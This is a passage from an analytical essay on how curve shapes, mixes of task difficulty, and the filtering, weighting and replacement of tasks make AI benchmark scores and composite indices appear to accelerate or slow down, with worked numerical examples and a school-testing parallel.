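These percentages also assume a symmetric curve. The several-steps argument leads to a lopsided one, in which accuracy is exp(−a/C^α) for compute C and constants a and α. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a Gompertz curve when plotted against log compute. Such a curve rises quickly at first and approaches its ceiling more slowly. According to *Normalized Gompertz wavelets and their application* (2023), it stops speeding up and starts slowing at 1/e of its ceiling, or about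 36.8%, and accelerates most at about 7.3%. The direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, which forecast better than a logistic link, also has this form.

On a written-answer task at 45%, gains are still growing if the curve is logistic but already shrinking if it is Gompertz. A logistic curve starts to slow at exactly 50%, but for real tasks that mark is only a rough guide, and the slowdown may well begin earlier.

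### How the horizontal axis moves the turning point

Whether a curve accelerates also depends on what it is plotted against. Khatri and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. They related the share of problems solved, R, to the training compute C by

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting level, A is the level at which the run flattens out, and C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain has been made. A depends on the model and the training method as well as on any faults in the problems. The formula is a logistic curve in ln C, because (C_mid/C)^B equals e^(−B(ln C − ln C_mid)). The exponent B acts as the slope k, and on a logarithmic axis the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing halfway through its gain.

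On an ordinary axis, where each extra unit of compute takes up the same width, the curve turns earlier. Let s be the share of the total gain achieved so far. Since ln C rises by 1/C for each extra unit of compute, the speed is

ds/dC = B s (1 − s) / C

Differentiating again gives

d²s/dC² = B s (1 − s) [B(1 − 2s) − 1] / C²

The curve accelerates only while the expression in square brackets is positive, which happens when s is below (B − 1)/(2B). If B is 1 or less, the curve never accelerates, and each extra unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the one before. With B = 2, the curve starts to slow at 25% of the total gain. This point stays below 50% however large B becomes.

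The ten curves that Khatri and colleagues report for their large-scale runs have exponents from 1.09 to 2.44. On an ordinary compute axis, they would change from speeding up to slowing down after 4% to 30% of the gain. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), and its fitted curve has an exponent B of 1.70 and a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours. That curve begins to slow at 10,909 GPU-hours on a logarithmic axis, but at about 4,900 on an ordinary axis, after 21% of the gain.

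These fits are weaker evidence about the beginning of the curve. The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the share of problems solved rose quickly and almost linearly. Each curve also follows a single model through training, whereas a benchmark plot compares finished models.

The choice of axis has an even larger effect for initial training on text. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute under the Chinchilla scaling law, an estimate of how loss falls with compute. That implies α of about 0.15. On an ordinary compute axis, their Gompertz curve switches from speeding up to slowing down at an accuracy of e^(−(1 + 1/α)), which is about 0.06%, or one correct answer in 1,800, so almost the whole visible climb would be a slowdown. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve speeds up until accuracy reaches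 37%. The calculation treats the tokens of an answer as independent, so the exact figure means little, but the difference between the axes is very large.

If compute C multiplies by a constant factor g every year, ln C rises by ln g each year, so accuracy that is logistic in ln C is also logistic in time, with a slope of B ln g per year. Fogelson and colleagues write the growth of a frontier model's effective compute as the product of three yearly factors, one for investment, one for hardware efficiency, and one for algorithms and data. Because the logarithms of these factors add, the logarithm of effective compute still rises in a straight line if all three factors stay constant.

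For a hypothetical task with B = 0.8, accuracy plotted against compute would never accelerate. If compute grew tenfold every year, accuracy plotted against time would accelerate until it reached 50%, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take about 2.4 years. If compute tripled every year instead, the climb would take five years, but accuracy would still stop accelerating at 50%. A constant growth rate affects how long the acceleration lasts, but not the accuracy at which it ends.

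If the growth rate changes, the turning point moves. Let x′ be the speed at which ability grows over time and x″ its acceleration. For a logistic task with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the acceleration of the score over time is

k p (1 − p) [x″ + k(1 − 2p)(x′)²]

The term x″ is the real acceleration in ability, and the term after it comes from the shape of the curve. When ability grows steadily, x″ is zero, so any acceleration in the score comes only from the curve's shape. When ability accelerates, the score can keep accelerating past 50%, and when ability growth slows, the score starts to slow before 50%. At 50%, the shape term is zero, so any acceleration there is real. An average over many tasks has no such point because the tasks reach their midpoints at different times.

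## How averaging many tasks can make the total speed up

Even when ability rises at the same steady pace, the average score across many tasks with logistic curves can still be speeding up at 60% or already slowing at 40%, depending on the mix of easy and hard tasks.

### The speed of an average

Write the aggregate score as

A(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ(x)

where pᵢ is the accuracy on task i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. To begin with, let every task have a floor of zero, a ceiling of 100% and the same slope k, so that tasks differ only in their difficulty bᵢ. Each task then climbs at the rate k pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the total climbs at the weighted average of these rates:

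A′(x) = Σ wᵢ k pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Its acceleration is

A″(x) = Σ wᵢ k² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ)

Tasks with scores below 50% add to the acceleration, most strongly at about 21%, and tasks with scores above 50% subtract from it, most strongly at about 79%.

Plotted against ability x, the rate k p(1 − p) at which a single task's accuracy rises is a symmetric bump, f(x − b), centred on the task's difficulty b. The bump's height is k/4, and the area under it is 1 because accuracy rises from 0 to 1. The speed of the total is the sum of all the tasks' bumps, each scaled by its task's weight.

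With a large number of tasks, a smooth curve g(b) can describe how much weight lies at each difficulty. The sum becomes an integral:

A′(x) = ∫ g(b) f(x − b) db

This operation, called a convolution, smooths the difficulty distribution by replacing its value at each point with an average of nearby values. Half of the bump's area lies within about 1.1/k of its centre, and four fifths lies within about 2.2/k. The total therefore rises faster when more of the benchmark's weight lies close to the models' current ability.

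Substituting u = x − b and differentiating again gives

A″(x) = ∫ g′(x − u) f(u) du

This is the slope of the difficulty distribution, averaged over the same neighbourhood. If ability grows steadily, the total therefore speeds up exactly where the smoothed difficulty distribution is rising, which means the models are moving from a region with fewer tasks into a region with more. This condition does not depend on the current score. If ability itself speeds up or slows down, the score's growth over time contains a further term.

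The total can accelerate even if individual tasks don't follow smooth S-curves, which matters because there is little evidence that single questions do. As k becomes very large, the bump narrows to a spike and each task jumps from failure to success at its own difficulty. The total is then the share of the weight that lies below the models' ability, and its speed at x is g(x), so it still accelerates wherever g rises. The effect depends on each task being worth a fixed number of points that a model can gain only once. The argument doesn't cover tasks on which better models do worse, because those tasks subtract points as ability rises.

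A task with floor c and ceiling d adds only wᵢ(d − c) to the total climb, so a four-option question with a floor of 1/4 and a ceiling of 1 counts for three quarters as much as a written-answer question of equal weight. A steeper task has a taller, narrower bump with the same area, so it adds the same number of points over a shorter range of ability. When slopes differ, the width of the smoothing varies from task to task and the simple smoothing rule no longer holds exactly, but the total's slope is still a sum of bumps.

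### Ten tasks at a steady pace

This example uses ten equally weighted tasks, each with a slope of k = 2. One has difficulty 1, two have difficulty 2, three have difficulty 3 and four have difficulty 4. Ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. The table breaks down each year's percentage-point gain in the total by the tasks that produced it. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

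| Period | Difficulty 1 (one task) | Difficulty 2 (two tasks) | Difficulty 3 (three tasks) | Difficulty 4 (four tasks) | Gain in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Year 1 to 2 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 15.1 |
| Year 2 to 3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 24.1 |
| Year 3 to 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 15.2 | 28.8 |
| Year 4 to 5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 18.6 |
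| Year 5 to 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The score goes from 1.6% to 8.0%, 23.1%, 47.2%, 76.0%, 94.6% and 99.2% in successive years. The yearly gain grows through the fourth year, when it is four and a half times the first year's gain, even though the models are not improving any faster.

Each task's accuracy rises by 10, 38, 38 and then 10 percentage points over the four years centered on its midpoint. In the first year, only the single task at difficulty 1 is near its midpoint. By the fourth year, the three tasks at difficulty 3 and the four at difficulty 4 are all improving quickly. The average's yearly gains grow because each level of difficulty has more tasks than the one before, and they drop sharply after year 4 because there are no tasks at difficulty 5.

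Reversing the mix gives four tasks at difficulty 1, three at 2, two at 3 and one at 4. Another mix, for comparison, has two tasks at each difficulty from 1 to 5. Ability rises exactly as before.

| Year | Mostly hard: score | Gain | Mostly easy: score | Gain | Even: score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | – | 5.4% | – | 2.8% | – |
| 1 | 8.0% | 6.4 | 24.0% | 18.6 | 12.8% | 10.0 |
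| 2 | 23.1% | 15.1 | 52.8% | 28.8 | 30.4% | 17.6 |
| 3 | 47.2% | 24.1 | 76.9% | 24.1 | 50.0% | 19.6 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 28.8 | 92.0% | 15.1 | 69.6% | 19.6 |
| 5 | 94.6% | 18.6 | 98.4% | 6.4 | 87.2% | 17.6 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 4.6 | 99.8% | 1.4 | 97.2% | 10.0 |

On the mostly easy mix, the gains are the same numbers in the opposite order: 18.6, 28.8, 24.1, 15.1 and 6.4. Someone watching this benchmark from year 1 onwards would conclude that progress was slowing. The even mix gives an almost straight line from year 1 to year 5, with gains between 17.6 and 19.6 points. The same models, improving at the same rate, appear to accelerate on one benchmark, slow down on another and improve steadily on a third.

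All three totals speed up at the start and slow down at the end, as does the total for any mix of logistic tasks. While ability is below the easiest task's difficulty, every task's score is below 50% and accelerating. Once ability passes the hardest task's difficulty, every score is slowing. What happens in between depends on the mix of tasks, and this middle period may be most of a benchmark's useful life if its tasks vary widely in difficulty.

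The mix of tasks also determines when the total stops speeding up, and at what score. The mostly hard total stops speeding up after about three and a half years, at about 62%. The mostly easy total does so after about a year and a half, at 38%, and the even one at 50%. At year 3.5, just before the mostly hard total turns, the task at difficulty 1 is at 99%, those at difficulty 2 are at 95%, those at difficulty 3 are at 73% and those at difficulty 4 are at 27%. Six of the ten tasks are already slowing down, but the combined speeding up of the four at difficulty 4 is still slightly larger.

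A mix of task difficulties can also have two peaks, as when a benchmark combines school-level and research-level questions with few in between. The total rises as models master the easy batch, slows while their ability is between the two levels, and speeds up again as they start to solve the hard batch. For two equal batches with the same slope k, this slowdown appears when their difficulties are more than about 2.6/k apart, or 1.3 units in the examples above. With a smaller gap, the two climbs merge into one. Someone who saw only the score might mistake the slowdown for a slump in AI progress and the second climb for a breakthrough, even though ability grew at the same rate throughout.

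### How spread flattens the total

The task difficulties in the mostly hard and mostly easy mixes are equally spread out, with a standard deviation of exactly 1. The mixes differ only in which side is heavier. This lopsidedness determines where the total switches from speeding up to slowing down, while how steep it can get depends on the spread.

An approximation from statistics makes the effect of spread easy to calculate. Suppose the task difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The total is then a logistic curve averaged over that distribution, an integral with no simple exact formula. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, a paper on getting reliable probabilities from image classifiers, derives the usual approximation.

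The shortcut begins by replacing the logistic curve with a normal one. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is S-shaped as well, and Φ(z√(π/8)) has the same slope in the middle as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Averaging Φ over a normal spread is easy, because the sum of two independent normal quantities is normal and their variances add. The result is exactly another Φ, only stretched out. Converting it back to a logistic curve gives, in the formula of *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) with this benchmark's quantities put in,

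A(x) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−K(x − m))), where K = k / √(1 + πk²s²/8)

So the total is also approximately a logistic curve, centred on the average difficulty, with a slope K lower than the individual tasks' slope k. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook that uses the same approximation, notes that the flattening grows with the variance.

The threshold argument for S-curves, in which luck decides the close calls, also explains the step where the variances add. When a task is drawn at random from a varied benchmark, its difficulty also varies by chance. This variation blurs the threshold in the same way as variation in luck, so someone who sees only the total can't tell how much of the blur comes from each.

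The table shows the result for tasks with k = 2 when ability rises by one unit a year.

| Standard deviation of difficulty (s) | Slope of the total (K) | Top speed (points a year) | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 42 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 31 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 19 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 13 | 8.5 |

A wider spread of task difficulty makes the apparent acceleration weaker but longer. With s = 1, the strongest acceleration is less than two fifths of what it would be if all tasks were equally difficult, because it falls with the square of the slope. The climb from 10% to 50%, during which the gains grow, takes 1.8 years instead of 1.1. With s = 3, the same climb takes more than four years. A benchmark with a wide spread of tasks can therefore show several years of mild acceleration, which is harder to dismiss as an artefact than a sudden jump.

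The formula is only an approximation. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) matches the two curves differently and gets 3/π² (about 0.30) instead of π/8 (about 0.39). For k = 2 and s = 1, that gives a slope of 1.34 instead of 1.25, while averaging the curve numerically gives 1.21 at the midpoint. The formula can be further off for mixes that are not bell-shaped. For the even mix of ten tasks, it would predict a top speed of about 25 points a year, but the actual top speed is 19.8. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the formula always puts the turning point at 50%, so it can't reproduce the early and late turns of the lopsided mixes.

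When the spread is large, K is close to 1.6/s for any k. With s = 3, doubling the slope of every task from 2 to 4 would make the total less than 3% steeper. An analyst can then use the steepness of a benchmark curve to estimate the range of its tasks, but can infer almost nothing from it about how abruptly models master any one of them. The same caution applies to the reinforcement-learning curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted. Each point averages 1,000 held-out problems with 16 attempts at each, so the fitted exponent describes the whole collection of problems.

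A simple identity gives the flattening for any mix with a common slope. The average of p(1 − p) over the tasks equals the average of p minus the average of p². The latter is A² + V, where V is the variance of the accuracies across tasks. Hence

A′ = k [A(1 − A) − V]

A single task with accuracy A would climb at k A(1 − A). The total climbs more slowly, and the gap is larger when the tasks differ more in accuracy at that moment. For example, when the even mix is at 50%, A(1 − A) is 0.25 and V is 0.15, so the total climbs at two fifths of the speed of a single task at 50%. The mostly hard total can keep speeding up beyond 50% because, although A(1 − A) is then shrinking, V shrinks faster as accuracy on the many hard tasks approaches accuracy on the easy ones.

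### Jagged tasks and a smooth average

Individual tasks in real benchmarks rarely have curves as regular as these. The best-documented example of irregular curves adding up to a regular one is *EdgeBench*, a benchmark published in July 2026 by ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese internet company ByteDance. It has 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific data analysis and formal mathematics. On the tasks where human effort was recorded, experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

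The horizontal axis in this study is the time an AI agent has spent on a task, not model ability or training compute. An agent is a trained model that works on its own with software tools, submits solutions, receives feedback from a hidden judge and tries again. ByteDance Seed gave each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three 12-hour runs on every task and tracked the best score so far.

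Seen one at a time, the runs are messy. Some rise steadily, others stay flat for hours and then jump. In one task the agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. A GPT-5.5 agent raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved that score by even a tenth of a point. Yet when ByteDance Seed averaged the 402 runs of each model, the result was a smooth curve, close to

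S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is working time, S_max is the upper limit, t_mid is the halfway time and β is the steepness. Khatri and colleagues used the same logistic form, with compute in place of time. The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the averaged scores of every model.

The fitting error falls steadily as more tasks are averaged, from one up to all 134. Much of this happens because averaging smooths out jumps in individual task scores. A 40-point jump on one task moves the average of all 134 by only 0.3 points, and jumps at different times blend together.

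It is less clear how much the good fit depends on using the logistic in particular. The study also fitted three other S-shaped curves to the full runs, which included longer ones of 28 and 72 hours on fewer tasks. The logistic had a typical error of 0.390 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 0.398 for the normal version, 0.402 for the Gompertz and 0.404 for the Weibull. A straight line in log time did clearly worse at 0.717, though even that is well under one point. ByteDance Seed acknowledges that its preference for the logistic "cannot rest on fit" and defends it with a theory of how agents work.

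In that theory, each task consists of many small parts, and each part the agent solves helps it solve others. For instance, a working program makes later debugging possible. The rate of progress is then proportional to the share already solved multiplied by the share still unsolved, which gives a logistic curve. The normal version fits almost as well, and it arises when the agent works through difficulties that are spread in a bell shape along the log-time axis. The same mechanism shapes the total in the ten-task examples.

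ByteDance Seed rejects this interpretation because agents build on earlier work. To test whether they do, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with only the best one counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1. This is good evidence that scores don't rise just because the agent gets more tries. It doesn't rule out the explanation that tasks vary in difficulty, since an agent can build on earlier work and still reach the easier parts of a benchmark sooner than the harder ones.

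The theory includes a theorem that the average of many jagged task curves converges to a single logistic curve if, among other conditions, their midpoints and speeds are concentrated around common values. If the midpoints are scattered, the average is still smooth and may still be S-shaped, but its fitted midpoint and slope describe the mix of tasks and can change with the period observed. If the speeds differ, the average isn't logistic either. Suppose half the tasks have a slope of 4 and half a slope of 1, all with the same midpoint. At the midpoint, the total climbs like a logistic curve with a slope of 2.5. Two units later, that curve would have reached 99%, but the total is only at 94% because the slower tasks lag behind.

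An excellent fit does not show that these conditions hold, because the data would look much the same whether or not the tasks were closely aligned. By the approximation for normal spread, the average of logistic curves with widely scattered midpoints is nearly logistic, with a lower slope.

Curves fitted to only the first six and a half hours of the 12-hour run predicted the rest with a typical error below one point for every model. Such forecasts are useful for deciding how long to let an agent run, but large errors were unlikely here because the averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hour 6 and hour 12.

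The averages rose more slowly as working time increased, so these results aren't evidence of acceleration. The average for Opus 4.8 was 39.0 after two hours and then rose by 6.7, 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points in successive two-hour periods. The gains for the other four models also shrank, with one tiny exception. The study supports the claim that an average over many irregular tasks can be smooth enough to describe with a formula. It doesn't show whether a benchmark average speeds up as models improve, because it tracks scores over working time.

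*EdgeBench* reports one result about successive models, which looks much more like acceleration. On 18 of the tasks, where models start from similar scores of about 7 points, the number of points gained in the first two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *EdgeBench* describes this as a doubling of "learning speed" about every three months. The similar starting scores help separate what a model learns during the run from what it already knew. But learning speed here is the average gain on a bounded score over a fixed set of tasks, so part of the doubling could reflect the nearly exponential start of an S-curve, as the 18 tasks come within reach one after another. The point gains alone can't show how large that part is.

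### The share of pupils who pass

School testing has a close parallel. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, the United States judged schools largely by the percentage of pupils who scored above a fixed cut-off and so counted as "proficient". *The problem with "proficiency"* (Ho, 2008) examines the limitations of this statistic. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) cautions that the percentage depends heavily on the cut-off and can mislead people about trends in performance and gaps between groups.

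Suppose pupils' scores follow a normal distribution, and every pupil improves by half a standard deviation from each test to the next. If the cut-off for proficiency is 1.5 standard deviations above the initial average, the share of proficient pupils goes from 6.7% to 15.9%, 30.9% and 50.0%. The gains are 9.2, 15.0 and 19.1 points, so the school seems to be improving faster and faster. If the cut-off is at the initial average, the share for the same pupils goes from 50.0% to 69.1%, 84.1% and 93.3%, and the gains shrink from 19.1 to 15.0 and then 9.2 points.

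In a school, many pupils move past one fixed cut-off, whereas on a benchmark, successive models move past many fixed tasks. The arithmetic is the same because both percentages measure how often ability has reached difficulty. The percentage of proficient pupils corresponds to a very large k, where a model either fails or passes each task. The choice of cut-off matters because it determines whether the dense part of the distribution has yet to cross it or already has.

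A cut-off also distorts the gap between groups. If one group starts one standard deviation ahead of another and both improve by half a standard deviation per test, the distance between them stays the same. But with the higher cut-off, set 1.5 standard deviations above the weaker group's initial average, the gap in the proficient share is 24 percentage points on the first test, then 34, 38, 34 and 24 on the next four. Similarly, if two AI developers' models stayed the same distance apart in ability, their gap on a benchmark would widen and then close.

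AIR's remedy is to use measures that reflect changes across the whole distribution, including at the cut-off. Schools can do this because they have each pupil's score. The equivalent for a benchmark is to publish accuracy for each task, which would show how many tasks the models have already mastered and how many they are just starting to solve.

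## How the choice and replacement of tasks bends the total

The mix of easy and hard tasks was given in the ten-task examples, but people choose it in a real benchmark, usually with the current models in mind. A test that every leading model passes can't rank them, so benchmark authors look for questions the models fail, and the maintainers of composite scores drop tests the models have mastered. Both habits put much of the weight on tasks slightly too hard for the best models, and a total speeds up as models reach a range of difficulty that contains more tasks.

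### Questions chosen because models fail them

This practice was already common when OpenAI tested GPT-3. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* describes how many language benchmarks included only questions that some tested model had answered wrongly. Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), which asks whether a statement is consistent with a short text, went further. Its questions were collected in three rounds. In each round, workers tried to write questions that would fool a model trained on the earlier rounds. Scores on this test had barely begun to rise with the largest GPT-3 model. In most other categories, scores started and ended at similar levels and improved at similar rates. Finnveden attributes this partly to how the tasks were selected, since all of them were meant to suit the language models of the time.

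Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. Under a 2026 rule, the company counts only 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in the second version of CritPt. It leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models all solved in all five attempts. Suppose a model solves those 30 and 19 of the other 40. It scores 70% on the full set and 47.5% on the hard subset. Each further problem it solves adds 1.4 points to the first score and 2.5 to the second, so the same progress looks 1.75 times as fast on the hard subset.

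That rule is lenient. A problem that every model solves 98% of the time has only about an even chance of being solved in all 35 independent attempts, so the hard subset may still contain problems that the models have nearly mastered.

Stricter filtering changes the shape of the curve as well as how fast it rises. For example, a benchmark might start with eight equally weighted tasks, one at each difficulty from 1 to 8, all with a slope of 2. The best model has an ability of 3 when the designers assemble the benchmark, and they discard the three tasks it solves at least half the time. The table compares the full set with the five tasks that remain, for models that gain one unit of ability a year.

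| Ability of the best model | All eight tasks | Gain (points) | Five hardest tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | – | 0.1% | – |
| 2 | 19.0% | 11.0 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 3 (authors filter) | 31.3% | 12.3 | 2.8% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 43.8% | 12.5 | 12.8% | 10.0 |
| 5 | 56.2% | 12.5 | 30.4% | 17.6 |
| 6 | 68.7% | 12.5 | 50.0% | 19.6 |

On the full set, progress is almost perfectly steady. On the filtered set, the same models seem to make no progress for two years and then improve rapidly, because filtering removed the tasks that would have shown the earlier progress. A chart that begins in the year of the filtering still shows gains of 10.0, 17.6 and 19.6 points.

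Filtering can also produce a jump without any progress. Suppose authors try each candidate question once on one model and keep only the questions it gets wrong. The model's true accuracy is 20% on a third of the candidates, 50% on another third and 80% on the rest. It scores zero on the questions that were kept by construction, but some of its failures were bad luck, so it would score about 38% on a second run. An equally able successor would also score about 38%, so a chart of the two models would show a jump from 0% to 38%.

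Stricter marking can also make a test harder without changing any of its tasks. AutomationBench asks agents to carry out office work across several business applications. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a model receives credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on a task if it breaks one of the task's rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure in September 2026, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of tasks. Whether Astra appears to be past the middle of the benchmark therefore depends on whether partial credit is given.

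### The same results under different weights

Someone who combines several tests also has to decide how much each one counts. In an invented example, a knowledge test has 900 questions and two coding tests have 50 each. Three successive models score 80%, 84% and 86% on the knowledge test, 10%, 20% and 40% on the first coding test, and 5%, 10% and 20% on the second.

| Weighting | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First gain | Second gain |
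|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per question | 72.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Equal per category | 43.8% | 49.5% | 58.0% | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Equal per test | 31.7% | 38.0% | 48.7% | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Equal per test, first coding test split in two | 26.3% | 33.5% | 46.5% | 7.3 | 13.0 |

Progress slows if every question counts equally and speeds up under the other three schemes. The last row assumes that both halves of the split test give the same scores as the whole. Splitting a test doubles its weight relative to the others without adding any information. In an average of ten tests, the split test's share rises from 10% to 18%.

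No way of weighting the tasks is neutral. Weighting each category equally reduced the late upturn in GPT-3's average, but Finnveden called that solution "hardly ideal". Equal weighting gives SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight benchmarks, the same weight as a single unusual test of SAT analogies.

Artificial Analysis sets the Intelligence Index's weights by hand. In the November 2026 version, CritPt's 40 physics problems carry 10% of the total, and accuracy on AA-Omniscience's 3,000 factual questions carries another 10%. One physics problem therefore counts as much as 75 factual questions. Fixed weights do prevent accidental double counting, because Artificial Analysis can report AA-Omniscience as two components and still hold their joint share at 15%. To avoid a related problem in its own index, Epoch AI uses only the corrected version of FrontierMath when a model has results on both the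 original and corrected versions. However, Epoch also enters FrontierMath's hardest tier as a separate benchmark, which gives that family of questions two entries.

### Replacing mastered tasks

Suppose that models score 97% on six of ten equally weighted tasks and 40% on the other four. The score is 74%. With a common slope k, the total rises per unit of ability at a rate of

k × (0.6 × 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 0.11k

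The six mastered tasks contribute less than a sixth of this. If the maintainers replace them with tasks on which the models score 40%, the score drops to 40% and the rate becomes

k × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24k

which is about twice as fast. With k = 1 and one unit of ability a year, the old set gained 11.0 points in the year before the swap and would have gained 10.9 in the year after it. The renewed set gains 24.4.

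A reader who sees both versions on one chart will notice the drop, but removing it to make the line continuous distorts the trend. Adding the lost 34 points to every new score makes the line bend sharply upward at the join and pass 100% in the second year. Multiplying the new scores by 74/40 is worse, because the line then passes 100% in the first year. With either adjustment, a point on the new set still represents less ability than a point on the old one.

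It is safer to split the published change into two parts. If A_old and A_new are the scores on the two versions, then

A_new(later model) − A_old(earlier model) = [A_new(later) − A_new(earlier)] + [A_new(earlier) − A_old(earlier)]

The first bracket is progress measured on the new tasks, and the second is the effect of the swap on an unchanged model. To separate them, the maintainers need to run at least one older model, and preferably several, on the new version.

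### What happened to one index in 2026

The Intelligence Index went through several such changes in one year. In January, as The Decoder reported, version 4.0 replaced three older tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge with CritPt, AA-Omniscience and a test of practical tasks from 44 professions. The top score fell from 73 to 50. In June, Artificial Analysis removed a test of instruction-following because it no longer separated the leading models well enough, and switched two other tests to harder sets of tasks. In September, one revision dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated test of scientific reasoning, and a later one added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Version 5 came out in October.

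CritPt's weight in the index also rose, from 6% in June to 10% in September, so each solved CritPt problem counted for two thirds more.

Several models have scores from before and after a revision:

| Model | June to August (v4.1 and v4.1.1) | September (v4.3) | October (v5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60 | 50 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 59 | 47 | |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 63 | 51 | |
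| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | | 53 | 57 |

Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August, with 63 points. A month later, after a revision of the index, GPT-6 Astra and a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, shared the top score of 53. The top score therefore fell by ten points even though two stronger models had arrived. The revision lowered Opus 5's own score by twelve points, to 51, and the two new models scored two points above that.

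Even that division is uncertain, because the revision lowered the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by twelve points each but Fable 5's by only ten. If Fable 5 were used to link the versions, Astra's 53 would correspond to 63 on the old scale, the same as Opus 5's old score, and the progress would disappear. The uncertainty in linking the versions is as large as the advance, and the published scores are rounded to whole points. Revisions can also raise scores, and Astra gained four points when version 5 replaced version 4.3.

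Revisions also change how big a step forward looks. Artificial Analysis put Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2, published on 4 September, and six points above it five days later on version 4.3. The new Terminal-Bench accounts for almost two of those six points, because Astra led by 19.2 points on that test and it carries a tenth of the weight.

A larger shift came with version 5, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had grown from 3 points to 12. The weights of that open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the wider gap to the larger share of private questions, which developers can't train their models on. That may well be part of the reason, but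 the report also names HLE-Diamond, a public test, as one of the two tests with the most glaring gaps. Kimi scored 37% on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, a difference that accounts for about three of the twelve points. Tasks whose difficulties lie between the abilities of two models will separate them widely whether or not the questions are private. The total can't show how much each explanation contributes.

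The timing of revisions also makes the pace of progress harder to measure. Artificial Analysis held back updates during several major model launches to keep the index stable, then issued one in September because the frontier was moving so quickly. That is sensible for people choosing a model, but it means the test is most likely to become more sensitive just when progress might really be accelerating. Artificial Analysis now charts progress over time with a separate index that estimates ability from many tests.

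### When selection speeds a score up and when it slows it down

Keeping every old task has the opposite effect from replacing them, and the average can flatten even while the models improve as fast as ever. If mastered tasks hold 60% of the weight, a ten-point gain on every other task raises the total by only four points. An index that adds tests without retiring any also becomes less sensitive to a gain on any one test. A ten-point gain on one test raises the average by one point if there are ten equally weighted tests, but by only half a point if there are twenty.

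There are still good reasons to keep old tests. Epoch AI includes HellaSwag and WinoGrande among the 59 benchmarks in its index. A plain average of all 59 would give weight to tests on which the best models have little left to gain. Epoch's index instead estimates ability from the whole pattern of scores, so easy tests do little harm, and they help place weaker models that would score near zero on everything newer.

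Tasks that are much too hard also make progress look slow, at least for a while. ANLI scores showed almost none of the improvement between the smallest GPT-3 model and the largest. Ho and colleagues add that when nearly all the scores on a new benchmark are low, their method tends to overestimate how hard it is. A long period of flat scores is therefore little help in predicting when they will start to rise.

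The choice of tasks is most likely to make scores appear to accelerate when a chart starts near the date when developers chose questions that the best models failed, or when someone joins scores from before and after tasks were replaced. Scores are more likely to appear to stagnate late in the life of a fixed test, or in an index that has accumulated many tests that models have already mastered.

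Regular replacement could even make a benchmark better at measuring the speed of progress. If every new version started at 40%, with tasks of the same slope and spread of difficulty, equal first-year gains would mean equal gains in ability, and a larger gain on a later version would be evidence of real acceleration. Gains on a fixed test can't be compared this way because the test's sensitivity changes as scores rise. However, slope and spread may differ between versions. Maintainers replace physics problems with other physics problems, but they also replace general-knowledge questions with week-long office projects, and matching starting scores don't show that one point represents the same amount of ability on both versions.

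## Forecasting from a partly completed curve

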